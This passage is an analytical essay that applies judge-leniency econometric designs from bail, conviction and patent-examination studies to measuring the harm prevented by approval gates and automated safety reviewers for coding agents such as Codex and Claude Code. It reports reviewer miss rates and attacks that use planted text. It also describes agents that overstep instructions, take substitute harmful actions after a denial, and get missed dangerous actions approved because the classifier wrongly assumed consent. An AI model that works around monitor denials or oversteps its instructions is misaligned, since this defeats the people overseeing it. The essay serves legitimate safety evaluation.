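Chyn and colleagues illustrate the required pattern with three judges who can each impose probation, a fine or community service. The researcher picks one sentence as the reference, say probation. Whenever two judges would sentence a defendant differently, one of them must choose probation. A single defendant whom one judge would fine and another would send to community service breaks the pattern. *Potential weights and implicit causal designs in linear regression* (2024) gives a counterexample to Bhuller and Sigstad's proof that such a pattern is necessary, so it is safer to treat the pattern as sufficient for a sensible estimate than as necessary for one.

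Some researchers may be able to avoid these conditions by choosing which judges to compare. Bhuller and Sigstad note that among judges who never acquit, any difference in imprisonment must come from choosing between prison and conviction without prison. Similarly, an analyst could compare only approvers who never write comments, if a company has enough of them.

### What happened in Norway, Virginia and Ohio

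Bhuller and Sigstad ran the regression on 31,428 Norwegian criminal cases from 2005 to 2009. When imprisonment was the only treatment, they estimated that it lowered the chance of reoffending within five years by 29.3 percentage points. Adding conviction as a second treatment changed that estimate only slightly, to 28.1 points. The estimated effect of conviction itself was a reduction of 22 points, but its standard error of 82 was too large to show whether conviction raises or lowers reoffending. Their tests of the conditions didn't reject at the 5% level, but two came fairly close (p-values of 0.08 and 0.12), and they suspect that a larger sample would have led to a rejection.

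Humphries and colleagues studied 183,381 felony cases in Virginia. They estimated that conviction without prison, compared with dismissal, raised the chance of a new felony charge within seven years by 23.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 5 to 43. Their test rejected both the single-scale model and the two-step model of how judges decide, so the estimate may contain the error from swaps. They argue that this error is probably small because earlier studies found that prison, relative to conviction alone, makes little difference to reoffending after release, which would put both effects in the formula close to zero. The argument is weaker for the first year, when many prisoners are still locked up and can't easily get new charges.

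Virginia judges also differ in their use of probation and fines, which come with many convictions. Humphries and colleagues cite several large randomised trials in which probation and parole conditions didn't affect reoffending, and a smaller body of work that found the same for fines. If those results apply in Virginia, differences in how judges use probation conditions won't bias a study of prison. This is a good way to dismiss a suspected second channel because it doesn't require assuming which judges use it. The same argument wouldn't justify ignoring closer monitoring of AI agents, because someone watching an agent can stop it mid-task.

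Kamat, Norris and Pecenco (2024), in *Conviction, Incarceration, and Policy Effects in the Criminal Justice System*, measured how much second channels distorted the usual regression estimates. Using records from Ohio's three largest counties, from the early 1990s to 2016, they compared those estimates with results from a model that lets judges disagree in many more ways, including swaps in both directions. Because the model is more flexible, it gives a range for each effect instead of a single number.

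The standard estimate was reliable for imprisonment. It showed 0.362 fewer offences per defendant over five years, and the parts due to violations of exclusion and monotonicity were small and statistically insignificant. Nearly all the defendants whose imprisonment depended on the judge would otherwise have been convicted without prison, so the estimate compared two clear alternatives. The standard estimate for conviction greatly overstated how much conviction increases crime, because it also picked up differences in imprisonment between judges. Treating both decisions as treatments in the same regression, the usual remedy, didn't remove the bias.

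Judges in the felony courts largely agreed about whom to convict. That probably explains much of the contrast, because when judges' conviction rates differ only slightly, their other decisions bias the estimated effect of conviction more. Approval gates are likely to have the same problem if approvers block nearly the same requests but differ widely in how they handle the rest.

The Ohio and Virginia results on felony convictions differ. In Ohio, Kamat and colleagues found little evidence that convictions affect later crime, though Humphries and colleagues reply that the Ohio ranges are too wide to rule out large effects in either direction. When Kamat and colleagues applied an earlier version of the Virginia team's alternative method to Ohio, the estimates usually fell outside the ranges from their own method. The Virginia result is therefore better evidence that conviction raises reoffending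 than of the size of the increase.

### Testing with outcomes and detention rates alone

Courts often keep no record of a judge's other decisions. *Judging Judge Fixed Effects* (Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie, 2019) presents a test that needs only each judge's detention rate and the average outcome of that judge's defendants. The test checks for two patterns that cannot occur if exclusion and monotonicity both hold.

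Suppose two judges each detain 40% of defendants. Under monotonicity, one of them detains everyone the other does, so with equal rates they must detain the same people. If detention is also the only way they affect convictions, their conviction rates must match, apart from chance. Conviction rates of 45% and 55% would mean that at least one assumption is false. With 1,000 defendants per judge, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 4 or 5 points.

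Now suppose one judge detains 40% of defendants and 45% are convicted, while another detains 42% and 50% are convicted. The stricter judge detains 2 more people per 100 and has 5 more convictions. That implies an effect of 2.5 convictions per detention, but detaining one person can add at most one conviction.

When there are many judges, the researcher plots their outcomes against their detention rates and fits a flexible curve. The test rejects if judges lie further from the curve than chance would explain, or if the curve is anywhere too steep to be a possible effect. If the researcher fits a straight line instead, the first check becomes the overidentification test from the disability study, which assumes the effect is the same for everyone.

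Frandsen and colleagues applied their test to bail hearings in Miami-Dade County and rejected the assumptions. Chyn and colleagues ran the same test on 91,282 Miami cases and 146 judges, and rejected them at the 1% level. A defendant's judge still predicted conviction after they accounted for the judge's release rate. They mention the judges' appointment of public defenders as a possible reason, but had no data on the judges' other decisions.

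They then used weaker assumptions to estimate that release before trial lowers the chance of conviction by 43 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 3 to 83. They couldn't check the first assumption, average exclusion. The second, average monotonicity, requires only that the judges who would release a given defendant have higher release rates, on average, than those who would not. In support of average monotonicity, they found that defendants of every type they examined were more likely to be released under lenient judges. The evidence is weak for violent charges, where the coefficient was 0.069 with a standard error of 0.108.

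### A sharper test

Frandsen and colleagues' test uses only each judge's average outcome, so it ignores whether the convicted defendants were detained or released. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) uses that information too. The invented figures below show what this information adds.

| Per 100 defendants | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
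| Released | 70 | 50 |
| Released and convicted | 20 | 25 |
| Detained and convicted | 24 | 27 |
| All convicted | 44 | 52 |

The strict judge detains 20 more people and has 8 more convictions, an apparent effect of 0.40 convictions per detention. That effect is possible, so it passes the slope check. But the number of people released and then convicted rises from 20 under the lenient judge to 25 under the strict one, which can't happen if monotonicity and exclusion both hold. Under monotonicity, the strict judge releases only people the lenient judge would also release, and under exclusion, those people fare the same whichever judge releases them. So either the strict judge treats released defendants differently, perhaps by denying them a public defender, or the strict judge releases some people the lenient judge would detain.

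If the assumptions hold, then as judges get stricter, the number of released defendants with any given outcome cannot rise, and the number of detained defendants with that outcome cannot fall. Coulibaly and colleagues checked this in bail data from a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson and rejected the assumptions for robbery, drug selling and drug possession.

All these rejections are hard to interpret because the tests check exclusion and monotonicity jointly, and judges often violate strict monotonicity, as Sigstad (2024) notes in *Marginal Treatment Effects and Monotonicity*. *Deterrence Effects*, which concerns pretrial supervision, argues that the standard design wrongly attributes every disagreement between judges to preferences rather than skill. A rejection may therefore mean only that some judges are better than others at spotting risky defendants.

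### Second channels that pass the tests

Passing the test is also inconclusive. Coulibaly and colleagues prove that whenever the data satisfy their rule, some set of defendants and judges could have produced the same data without violating either assumption, so no test that uses only outcomes, detention decisions and detention rates can do better. But the data can also satisfy the rule when a second channel exists.

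Both tests pass in the earlier example, even though approver B's warnings raised the estimate from 0.15 to 0.17. A approved 44 requests that do harm and 856 that don't, while B approved 10 that do and 690 that don't. Both numbers are lower for B, as the rule requires, and 0.17 is a possible effect.

Adding more approvers wouldn't reveal the effect of the warnings if stricter approvers send proportionately more of them. Harm would fall by 0.17 per additional block instead of 0.15, and every approver would still lie on a straight line. The overidentification test failed to detect the effect of appeals on disability applicants for much the same reason.

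Larger errors can also go undetected. If B sends no warnings and A prevents 30 harms by stepping in after approval, the estimate falls to zero, as calculated earlier, but the data still satisfy the rule. B's approved requests would do more harm than A's only if A prevented more than 30 harms, and even then the analyst would need enough requests to rule out chance. To find smaller effects, the analyst needs a record of what else the approvers did, or a separate check on requests that every approver would have approved.

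## Approval with changes: patent claims and edited tool calls

A patent's claims are numbered sentences that define what the inventor may stop others from making or selling. The US patent office keeps both the claims an inventor first requested and the claims it granted, so economists can measure how much an examiner changed a request before approving it.

An approver who rewrites an agent's command and then lets it run makes the same kind of decision. In a leniency design, these edits are a second channel through which the approver can affect outcomes. They also make the block rate ambiguous, because running a rewritten command is neither approving the agent's proposal nor refusing it.

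### How an application becomes a patent

The patent office sends each application to a group of examiners who specialise in its technology, and one of them reviews it. The first response is usually a rejection letter, but *Crafting Intellectual Property Rights* (Feng and Jaravel, 2020) explains that this is in effect an invitation to revise the text. The applicant can narrow the claims, argue, or give up.

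*Patent Examinations and Examiner Interviews* (2021) describes patent examination as a negotiation in which the examiner may meet the applicant and suggest wording to overcome the objections. The examiner may also write the final changes. Patent Trademark Blog's *What is a Patent Examiner's Amendment?* recommends accepting them because this saves another round of review. Suggesting claim wording looks a lot like the advice to firms that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues named as a possible threat to the exclusion restriction.

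Feng and Jaravel found that, in about 1.1 million patents granted between 2001 and 2015, the number of words per claim rose by an average of 57% between filing and grant, with a median increase of 25%. A longer claim is usually narrower, because a rival infringes only by matching every detail in it. For example, a claim to a chair with four legs covers more products than a claim to a chair with four metal legs and a padded seat.

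### What a first patent is worth to a startup

Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist (2020), in *What Is a Patent Worth?*, used a leniency design to estimate how much a startup gains from its first patent. They compared 34,215 first-time applicants and measured each examiner's leniency by the share of earlier applications the examiner had approved. Within a technology group and year, moving from an examiner at the 25th percentile of leniency to one at the 75th raised the chance of a patent by 11.8 percentage points. They estimated that a grant raised sales growth over the next five years by 79.5 percentage points and employment growth by 54.5 points, or about four more employees for the median startup, which had eight.

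Rejections in these data also result from negotiation. The patent office never irrevocably rejects an application, so Farre-Mensa and colleagues count an application as rejected when the applicant abandons it after an examiner's objections.

An estimate of 54.5 points with a divisor of 0.118 implies that startups with the more lenient examiner grew about 6.4 points more. If such examiners also added one point of growth in some other way, the estimate would be 8.5 points too high (1/0.118).

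Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues re-analysed 32,514 of these applications in 2026 with an estimator designed for data with many examiners and many control variables. The table gives the effect of a first grant in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Outcome | Original leniency measure | Re-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Files any later application | 26.5 (2.3) | 17.3 (5.5) |
| Wins any later patent | 25.0 (2.0) | 25.9 (5.0) |
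| Receives any citation to later patents | 21.0 (2.0) | 18.3 (4.9) |

The re-analysis confirms that a first patent leads to more innovation, but the effect on filing again is about a third smaller and all three estimates are much less precise. The sizes probably differ partly because the original measure can be biased when a regression includes thousands of controls, as this one did. The original standard errors also left out the uncertainty in each examiner's measured leniency. The re-analysis covers later patents and citations, so it doesn't test whether the employment and sales figures would hold up equally well.

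A better estimator doesn't correct for a second channel. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues instead defend the exclusion restriction by arguing that examiners make relatively narrow approval decisions and probably have no direct effect on how innovative a firm becomes. The evidence on patent claims makes this argument harder to accept.

### Examiners who grant equally often but narrow claims differently

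Feng and Jaravel compared examiners in the same technology group and year who granted the same share of applications but had applicants add different numbers of words. Patent assertion entities, firms that make money only by licensing patents and suing over them, bought a smaller share of the patents from examiners who had applicants add the most words than from those who had them add the fewest. The difference was about a quarter of the average purchase rate.

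They also estimated the total effect an examiner has on a granted patent, by any means. A difference of one standard deviation between examiners changed the number of citations by 24% and the chance of a lawsuit by 64%. Only 0.65% of patents are involved in lawsuits, so the 64% change is about 0.4 percentage points.

Feng and Jaravel found effects just as large after controlling for grant rates and for signs of an application's quality, such as the inventor's earlier patents. These controls matter because examiners who refuse more applications may grant patents only to better inventions. Their patents would then differ because of selection, even if the examiners never changed a word. Feng and Jaravel treat the link between added words and later lawsuits as only a correlation, because examiners who add many words may differ in other ways too.

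Kuhn and Thompson (2019), in *How to Measure and Draw Causal Inferences with Patent Scope*, used examiners' tendency to narrow claims as an instrument in its own right. They found that narrowing a patent makes it much less likely that anyone will declare it essential to a technical standard. They measured scope by the number of words in the first claim. According to the I3 Index, a catalogue of datasets, this measure agrees with patent attorneys' assessments.

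Scope also matters for startups. In *Quick or Broad Patents?*, Hegde, Ljungqvist and Raj (2021) studied 22,001 startups that won their first patent. They estimated that each additional independent claim (one that doesn't refer to another claim) raised the number of later patents by 5.9%. Researchers disagree about whether counting claims is a good way to measure scope. Kuhn and Thompson found the number of claims uninformative or misleading, while Marco, Sarnoff and deGrazia, in *Patent claims and patent scope*, present both the length and the number of independent claims as valid measures. Hegde and colleagues say their results also hold with other measures.

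These numbers give a rough idea of how much scope could matter. Suppose examiners at the 75th percentile of leniency leave 0.2 more independent claims in each patent than those at the 25th. The 0.2 is invented, but it's small next to the average of 3.7 independent claims per application. About 65% of applications succeed, so startups with the more lenient examiner would have 0.65 × 0.2 × 5.9%, or about 0.8%, more later patents because of scope alone. Dividing by 0.118 gives an error of about 6.5%. In the re-analysis, the estimated effect of a first grant is about 38% more later applications, so scope would account for roughly a sixth of it.

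The estimate could also err in the other direction, understating the value of a patent granted with its original claims. An examiner may have a high grant rate because they help applicants narrow their claims until the office can accept them. Startups with lenient examiners would then get more patents but narrower ones. Feng and Jaravel's comparison holds grant rates fixed, so it can't show which direction the error takes. If narrowing is unrelated to grant rates, average exclusion holds and the errors cancel.

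The employment estimate is probably less exposed to differences in scope. Hegde and colleagues found that scope had little effect on employment growth across all startups, although it increased growth among those that survived. Delay is a bigger concern, since they estimated that an extra year of examination lowers five-year employment growth by 12.8 points. If the more lenient examiner were also one month faster, that would add about 9 points to the estimated value of a grant. In a 2017 draft, Farre-Mensa and colleagues removed the part of leniency related to speed, and the results stayed within the original confidence intervals. That check was possible because the patent office records dates. The same check for scope requires the text of the claims before and after examination.

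### Four decisions at LangChain's gate

LangChain's software for building agents includes an approval gate for tool calls. A tool call is a model's instruction to run a particular function with particular inputs, such as writing some text to a file. The developer lists which tools need review and which of four possible decisions reviewers may make about each one. When the model proposes a call to a listed tool, the software saves the agent's state and pauses until a reviewer responds.

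| Decision | What happens to the call | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Runs as proposed | The tool's output |
| Edit | Runs with the reviewer's changes | The tool's output, normally after a note that a reviewer replaced the call |
| Reject | Does not run | A message with the reviewer's feedback |
| Respond | Does not run | The reviewer's reply, as if it were the tool's result |

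Only the first option, approving the call, leaves the reviewer no way to affect the outcome beyond the decision itself. LangChain intends the last option, replying in place of the tool, for tools that ask the user a question, where the person's answer is the result. It tells reviewers not to use a reply to refuse an action, because the model treats the reply as a successful result. If someone answers a request to delete a folder with "leave it for now", the agent may carry on as though the folder had been deleted.

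LangChain also advises reviewers to edit conservatively, because a significant change may lead the model to reconsider its approach and possibly run the tool several times or do something unexpected. Suppose an agent that needs disk space asks to delete logs older than 7 days, and the reviewer changes this to 90 days. The command runs but frees little space, so the agent may try again or look for something else to delete. The model would see from the note about the replaced call why the result differs from its request, but developers can switch the note off.

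Developers can also limit which decisions are available to reviewers. In LangChain's example, reviewers can choose any of the four decisions for writing files but can only approve or reject database commands. Removing the edit option closes this second channel, but it also means rejecting commands that needed only a small correction.

### What edits do to the estimate

In the worked example, approvers A and B block 100 and 300 of their 1,000 requests and end with 44 and 14 harms, which gives an estimate of 0.15. Suppose that B also edits 100 of the 700 always-approved requests, and that these edits halve the harm in that group from 14 to 7. If the log counts an edited request as approved, the estimate becomes

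(44 − 7)/200 = 37/200 = 0.185

The additional 0.035 is the 7 harms that B's edits prevented, divided by the 200 additional refusals.

If the log records B's edits as blocks, B has 400 blocks, the gap grows to 300 requests, and the estimate becomes 37/300, or about 0.12. This correctly measures the average effect of stopping an action from running as proposed. But it combines 200 refusals that prevented 30 harms (0.15 per refusal) with 100 edits that prevented 7 (0.07 per edit), so it doesn't show that a refusal prevented more than twice as much harm, on average, as an edit.

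Dropping the edited requests from the data doesn't solve the problem either, because it removes them from B's total but leaves similar requests in A's, which undoes the random assignment. If the edited requests included 7 harmful ones and B fixed them all, the estimate would be 0.155. If they included all 14 harmful ones and B fixed half, it would be 0.189.

Edits can also cause harm, as LangChain's warning suggests. If the agent responded to B's edits with 3 harmful repeat calls, B's total would rise to 10 and the estimate would fall from 0.185 to 0.17. With 10 such calls, the estimate would fall to 0.135, and the refused actions would look less dangerous than they are.

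### More than one effect of approval

So far only B has edited requests, but a lenient approver may also edit requests that a strict one refuses. Suppose instead that A approves 140 of the 200 marginal requests unchanged and edits the other 60. Of those 60, 9 would have done harm as proposed, and A's edits fix 6 of them, so A's total number of harmful actions falls from 44 to 38.

| Who edits | Harms under A | Harms under B | Edits counted as approvals | Edits counted as blocks |
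|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 44 | 14 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| B edits 100 always-approved requests | 44 | 7 | 0.185 | 0.12 |
| A edits 60 marginal requests | 38 | 14 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The pattern reverses in the last row. Counting A's edits as approvals underestimates the harm of the blocked action, because some actions that ran under A were safer than the ones the agent proposed. Counting them as blocks overestimates it, because 3 of the edited commands still did harm under A but not under B.

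The effect of approving a marginal request therefore depends on whether the approver edits it. Compared with refusing, approving it unchanged adds 15 harms per 100 requests, while approving it with an edit adds 5. Similarly, the value of winning a patent to a startup depends on whether the patent is broad or narrow.

The general formula includes every way in which the two approvers' decisions can differ. Let m be the share of requests that A approves unchanged and B refuses, e the share that A approves unchanged and B edits, and f the share that A edits and B refuses. If no request moves the other way, then

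harm rate under A − harm rate under B = m × (harm prevented by refusing instead of approving unchanged) + e × (harm prevented by editing instead of approving unchanged) + f × (harm prevented by refusing instead of editing)

Counting edits as approvals means dividing this by m + f, and counting them as blocks means dividing by m + e. When e and f are both zero, the two methods give the same estimate. Otherwise the result depends on which requests the approvers edit, so two companies with equally dangerous agents could get different estimates because their approvers have different editing habits.

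A third approver can help separate the effects of B's edits and refusals, as the third judge did in the bail example. If C refuses the same 300 requests as B but never edits, C ends with 14 harms and B with 7, so B's edits prevented 7 harms. Subtracting that effect from the comparison between A and B brings the estimate back to 0.15. Feng and Jaravel's comparison of examiners with equal grant rates uses the same logic. With more approvers, the analyst could treat editing and blocking as separate treatments, subject to the conditions that apply to judges who make several decisions.

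If every strict approver edits, the analyst can still put an upper bound on the error by reading the edits. Suppose 90 of B's 100 edits changed only things like the wording of a message, and 10 changed which files or records a command would touch. If only those 10 could have prevented harm, and each prevented at most one harm, the error is at most 10/200, or 0.05. If the estimate is 0.185, the true value is then at least 0.135, as long as the edits didn't cause any harm.

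### Recording partial approvals

To study the edits, an analyst needs a log that keeps both the original command and the edited one. The JavaScript version of LangChain attaches the reviewer's decision to the messages that follow a rejection or a response, but not to the tool output that follows an approval or an edit, so an analyst can't use its standard labels to tell an edited command from one approved unchanged.

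The reviewer's answer can also differ from what the agent did. LangChain lets developers set a condition so that only some calls need review, and it checks that condition again when the agent resumes. If the condition no longer applies, the call runs even if the reviewer rejected it. A log of reviewers' answers would then show a block for an action that went ahead, so the analyst should compare those answers with a log of what ran.

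Other tools let people approve part of a request. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser interface in which people can rewrite a paragraph of an email, remove a step from a plan, or approve some parts of a code change and not others. The paper demonstrates the interface on three tasks but does not measure its effect on outcomes. The interface can also save edits for the agent to use in later sessions, which would extend their effect beyond the request under review.

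When an approver can approve only part of a request, the block rate depends on what the analyst counts. Suppose an agent proposes 100 code changes with ten parts each, and the approver removes one part from every change. The block rate is zero if each change counts as approved, 100% if any removal counts as a block, and 10% if each part counts as a separate request. Counting parts works best when each part can do harm on its own, and less well when removing one part breaks the others, because the approver has then changed the effects of parts that were counted as approved.

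### How often people edit agents' work

The best available numbers on editing come from *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on the development of an AI model whose developers recorded how they worked with agents. In 354 tasks, people substantively revised the agent's main output or asked for substantive revisions. The AI made the revisions after human feedback in 75.4% of those tasks, while a person edited the work directly in 19.2%. These were finished outputs such as code and reports, not actions waiting for approval, and they come from a single project with 56 participants. Direct edits may be more common at an approval gate, because editing one argument of a command is much quicker than rewriting a report.

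If approvers also prefer to ask for revisions, the log will show most changes as rejections followed by new requests. Suppose a fourth approver, D, is just like B but rejects those 100 always-approved requests with a message instead of editing them. The agent makes the changes that B would have made, and D approves the revised commands. B and D both have 7 harms, but B's block rate is 30% and D's is 40%. Comparing D with A gives an estimate of 0.12, while comparing B with A gives 0.185. Comparing B with D gives an estimate of zero, even though D's 100 additional refusals prevented the same 7 harms as B's edits.

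## Automated reviewers in Codex and Claude Code: denials that come with reasons

Codex and Claude Code are coding agents made by OpenAI and Anthropic. In both, a second AI model can act as the approver, so the user doesn't have to answer a prompt for every risky action. When this automated reviewer denies a request, the agent receives a reason and keeps working, as it did after approver D's rejections in the last example. The reason can affect what the agent does for the rest of the session. This violates the exclusion restriction if a denial from another approver would have had different consequences.

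### What the agent receives after a denial

Codex works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. It has to request approval to go beyond those limits, and Auto-review sends the request to a separate reviewer agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex receives the reviewer's rationale after a denial and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by other means. It may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise must stop and ask the user. After three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in the same turn, the software ends the turn. The user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may deny it again.

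In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model reviews shell commands, web requests and other actions that fixed rules don't settle. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls what follows a denial "deny-and-continue". The agent gets the denial as the result of its tool call, along with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to decide on the action. If the user approves it, auto mode resumes. Auto mode originally ended runs that reached the limit with nobody available to ask, but according to Anthropic's documentation, such runs now continue without the blocked action.

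In most Claude Code sessions, the reason given for a denial is only the name of the rule that the action matched, such as data exfiltration. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* notes that some sessions use a classifier model that writes a short explanation instead. Two agents could therefore learn different amounts from having the same action denied. An analyst who compares classifier models as strict and lenient approvers needs to know which ones write explanations.

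### How often the reviewers deny requests and make mistakes

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates OpenAI's internal use with 10,000 Codex actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex took a safer route after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. The approval rate on a sample of real requests was 99.1%. The paper also reports that Codex finds an acceptable solution after a denial in "more than half of cases".

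The reviewer's accuracy was tested on artificial cases because truly dangerous requests are rare. It denied 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 99.3% of attacks in which planted text led the agent to run an outsider's code, reveal secrets or upload data. Adding attacks that deleted or altered data lowered the denial rate for attacks to 90.2%, mainly because the reviewer rated the missed cases as not serious enough to block.

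Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by the company's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside, and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a 7% miss rate on attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research, down from 12% before Anthropic strengthened the classifier. It also compares auto mode favourably with human approval. It reports that after a block, Claude "usually" finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user, but gives no figure for either.

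*Shall We Approve?*, an outside test of auto mode, found more harm. It used other companies' models as both agent and classifier, so the results may not apply to Anthropic's own models. On 682 tasks in which carelessly following a request could do damage, 14.8% of runs ended in harm. The rate was 62.7% on tasks where an ordinary-looking tool contained harmful code that the classifier couldn't see. Replacing the classifier with an approver that first tried each command in a sandbox reduced these rates to 10.0% and 6.9%.

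Reviewers that approve about 99% of requests can differ only slightly in their block rates. If one blocks 1% and another 2%, and the stricter reviewer's explanations prevent one later harm per 1,000 requests, the estimate of harms prevented per block is too high by 0.10.

Anthropic's classifier could provide a wider gap because it works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and would block 8.5% of harmless actions on its own. The second rechecks every action the first blocks, using step-by-step reasoning, and lowers the rate to 0.4%. A company could use only the first stage in randomly chosen sessions and compare them with the rest. But the first stage gives no reasons, so the stricter approver would also be the less informative one. If reasons prevent harm, the estimate would be too low.

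### Substitute actions and reasons in the worked example

In the worked example, approver A blocks 100 of 1,000 requests and approver B blocks 300. They end with 44 and 14 harms, so the estimate is 0.15. Suppose now that agents sometimes do something else harmful after a refusal, and that these substitute actions cause an average of 0.02 harms per refusal, whoever refuses. A's total rises by 2 and B's by 6, giving

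(46 − 20)/200 = 0.13

As with the retries in the first section, this figure is the correct effect of blocking, but it understates the harm of the blocked action, which is still 0.15.

Suppose instead that there are no substitute actions, and that B writes reasons while A doesn't. After reading B's reasons the agent works more carefully, which prevents 5 later harms per 1,000 requests. The estimate becomes

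(44 − 9)/200 = 0.175

The estimate of 0.175 harms prevented per refusal is too high, whether or not the refusal comes with a reason. The blocked actions are no more dangerous than before, and a refusal without a reason still prevents only 0.15 harms. B's reasons prevent 5 later harms across 300 refusals, or about 0.017 each, so a refusal with one of B's reasons prevents about 0.167. The estimate is higher than this because it counts the harms prevented by B's reasons on the 100 requests that both approvers refuse, about 1.7 in total, as if B's 200 extra refusals had prevented them.

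If A wrote equally useful reasons, A's 100 refusals would prevent about 1.7 later harms too, and the estimate would be the correct 0.167.

| What follows a refusal | Harms under A | Harms under B | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44 | 14 | 0.15 |
| Substitute actions, whoever refuses | 46 | 20 | 0.13 |
| Useful reasons, whoever refuses | 42.3 | 9 | 0.167 |
| Useful reasons from B only | 44 | 9 | 0.175 |
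| Substitute actions, and useful reasons from B only | 46 | 15 | 0.155 |

In the last row the two influences nearly cancel, so the estimate happens to be close to the harm of the blocked action.

The general rule is short. Let h be the harm of the blocked action, b(j) approver j's block rate, and r(j) the later harm that each of j's refusals prevents. Harmful substitute actions make r(j) smaller and can make it negative. If r(j) is the same for every request that approver j refuses, then

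estimate = h + r(B) + b(A) × [r(B) − r(A)] / (gap in block rates)

The first two terms are the effect of a refusal by B. The last term is the error, which is zero when refusals by A and B have the same consequences, however large. When the consequences differ, the error grows with the number of requests that both approvers refuse. For reviewers that block 1.0% and 1.2% of requests, the formula multiplies any difference in the usefulness of their reasons by five.

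### What reasons add to a denial

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of giving reasons by keeping the rules the same and changing only the denial message. Five small and medium-sized Qwen language models served simulated retail, airline and telecom customers while a program blocked any action that broke company policy. Each model did the same 278 tasks with bare denials and with denials that named the broken rule and gave a hint.

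| All five models | Bare denial | Rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct actions denied | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions later carried out properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Tasks with a policy breach, according to an AI judge | 5.6% | 6.5% |

Reasons clearly changed what the agents did. Agents that received them repeated blocked calls less often and more often met the missing requirement, for example by asking the customer to confirm. The difference in recovery is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the differences in completed tasks and policy breaches are not. The experiment therefore gives no sign that reasons reduce harm, although the judge was a model and made mistakes. The recovery rates are much lower than OpenAI's "more than half", but Sankar and colleagues count only cases where the agent later carried out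 the same action with the requirement met, whereas OpenAI counts any acceptable solution.

A specific reason can help an agent find a safe way to finish. In one case in *Shall We Approve?*, a deployment tool would also have overwritten a source file. The approver gave this as its reason for blocking the tool, and the agent copied the project files itself. In another case, a database update would have deleted three tables. The agent made a backup and ran only the part of the update that the user needed. Nobody repeated these runs with denials that gave no reason, so it's unclear how much the reasons helped. Most of the approvers compared in the paper returned reasons through the same mechanism, which removes one difference between them but doesn't make their reasons equally informative.

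Agents also differ in how they respond to a block that comes with no reason. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on computers with restricted network access, files and privileges, where a blocked action produced an ordinary error. Some agents tried again, some took another route and some gave up. Under the strictest settings, Grok 4.5's task completion rate fell by 7.1 percentage points and its costs rose by 167%, while Claude Sonnet 5's completion rate fell by 18.3 points and its costs rose by 21%. The study measured task success and cost rather than harm, but these differences suggest that the effect of blocking one agent may not apply to another.

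*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far agents act on human feedback more generally. Its feedback utilization rate, from 0 to 1, reflects both whether the feedback was specific enough to act on and whether the agent used it in later work. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, scored 0.20 on coding tasks and 0.54 on research tasks when it worked with a simulated person as an equal partner. When the simulated person volunteered information at a fixed point, it scored 0.16 on coding and 0.60 on research.

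These scores are hard to translate into harm prevented. A low score may mean that the agent ignored useful feedback or that the feedback wasn't useful. In coding, the share of tasks completed rose from 52.2% to 63.5% even as the score fell. The feedback also concerned drafts and plans rather than denied actions, and a model simulated the person.

Wu and colleagues also report a result that is more relevant to gates. In tasks with actions that needed a person's permission, GPT-4.1 took no unauthorised action in 54% of cases when the person could only comment, and in 100% when the person could approve or veto actions.

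### Why the session may be the right unit

The worked example assumes that a decision on one request doesn't affect others. This assumption fails in Codex and Claude Code, where an early decision can change both what the agent later requests and how the reviewer responds. The agent can use the reason for a denial when it chooses its next actions, and the reviewers read parts of the earlier conversation. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions its classifier had missed, it found that the classifier often recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, sometimes because of an earlier approval of something similar.

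Suppose each session contains ten requests. If A and B each review 100 whole sessions, B's reasons affect only B's sessions, and the estimate is still 0.175. If a random draw instead sends each request in 200 shared sessions to A or B, the agent carries what it learned from B's reasons into requests that A reviews. The 5 prevented harms then divide about equally between A and B, as long as they concern requests that both would approve. A ends with 41.5 harms and B with 11.5, so the estimate falls to 30/200, or 0.15.

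Mixing approvers within sessions can thus be used to estimate the harm the blocked action would have caused, if the analyst can trace each harm to the request that caused it. But it hides the effect of blocking, because harm from substitute actions is also spread equally across A and B. To decide how strict a gate should be, a company needs to assign each session to a single approver and count all the harm in it.

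An analyst using session data still needs to count denials, rather than just record whether a session had any. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto contained a denial. That is far more than the share of single requests that automated reviewers typically deny, so an analyst might choose "at least one denial" as the decision under study. In the example, if denials are independent, 65% of A's sessions and 97% of B's would have at least one. A's sessions average 0.44 harms and B's 0.14. Dividing the difference of 0.30 by the 32-point gap gives 0.94 harms prevented per session with a denial, which is far too high for the effect of one denial because it includes the harm that second and third denials prevent. Dividing by the difference in the number of denials, 3 − 1, gives the correct 0.15.

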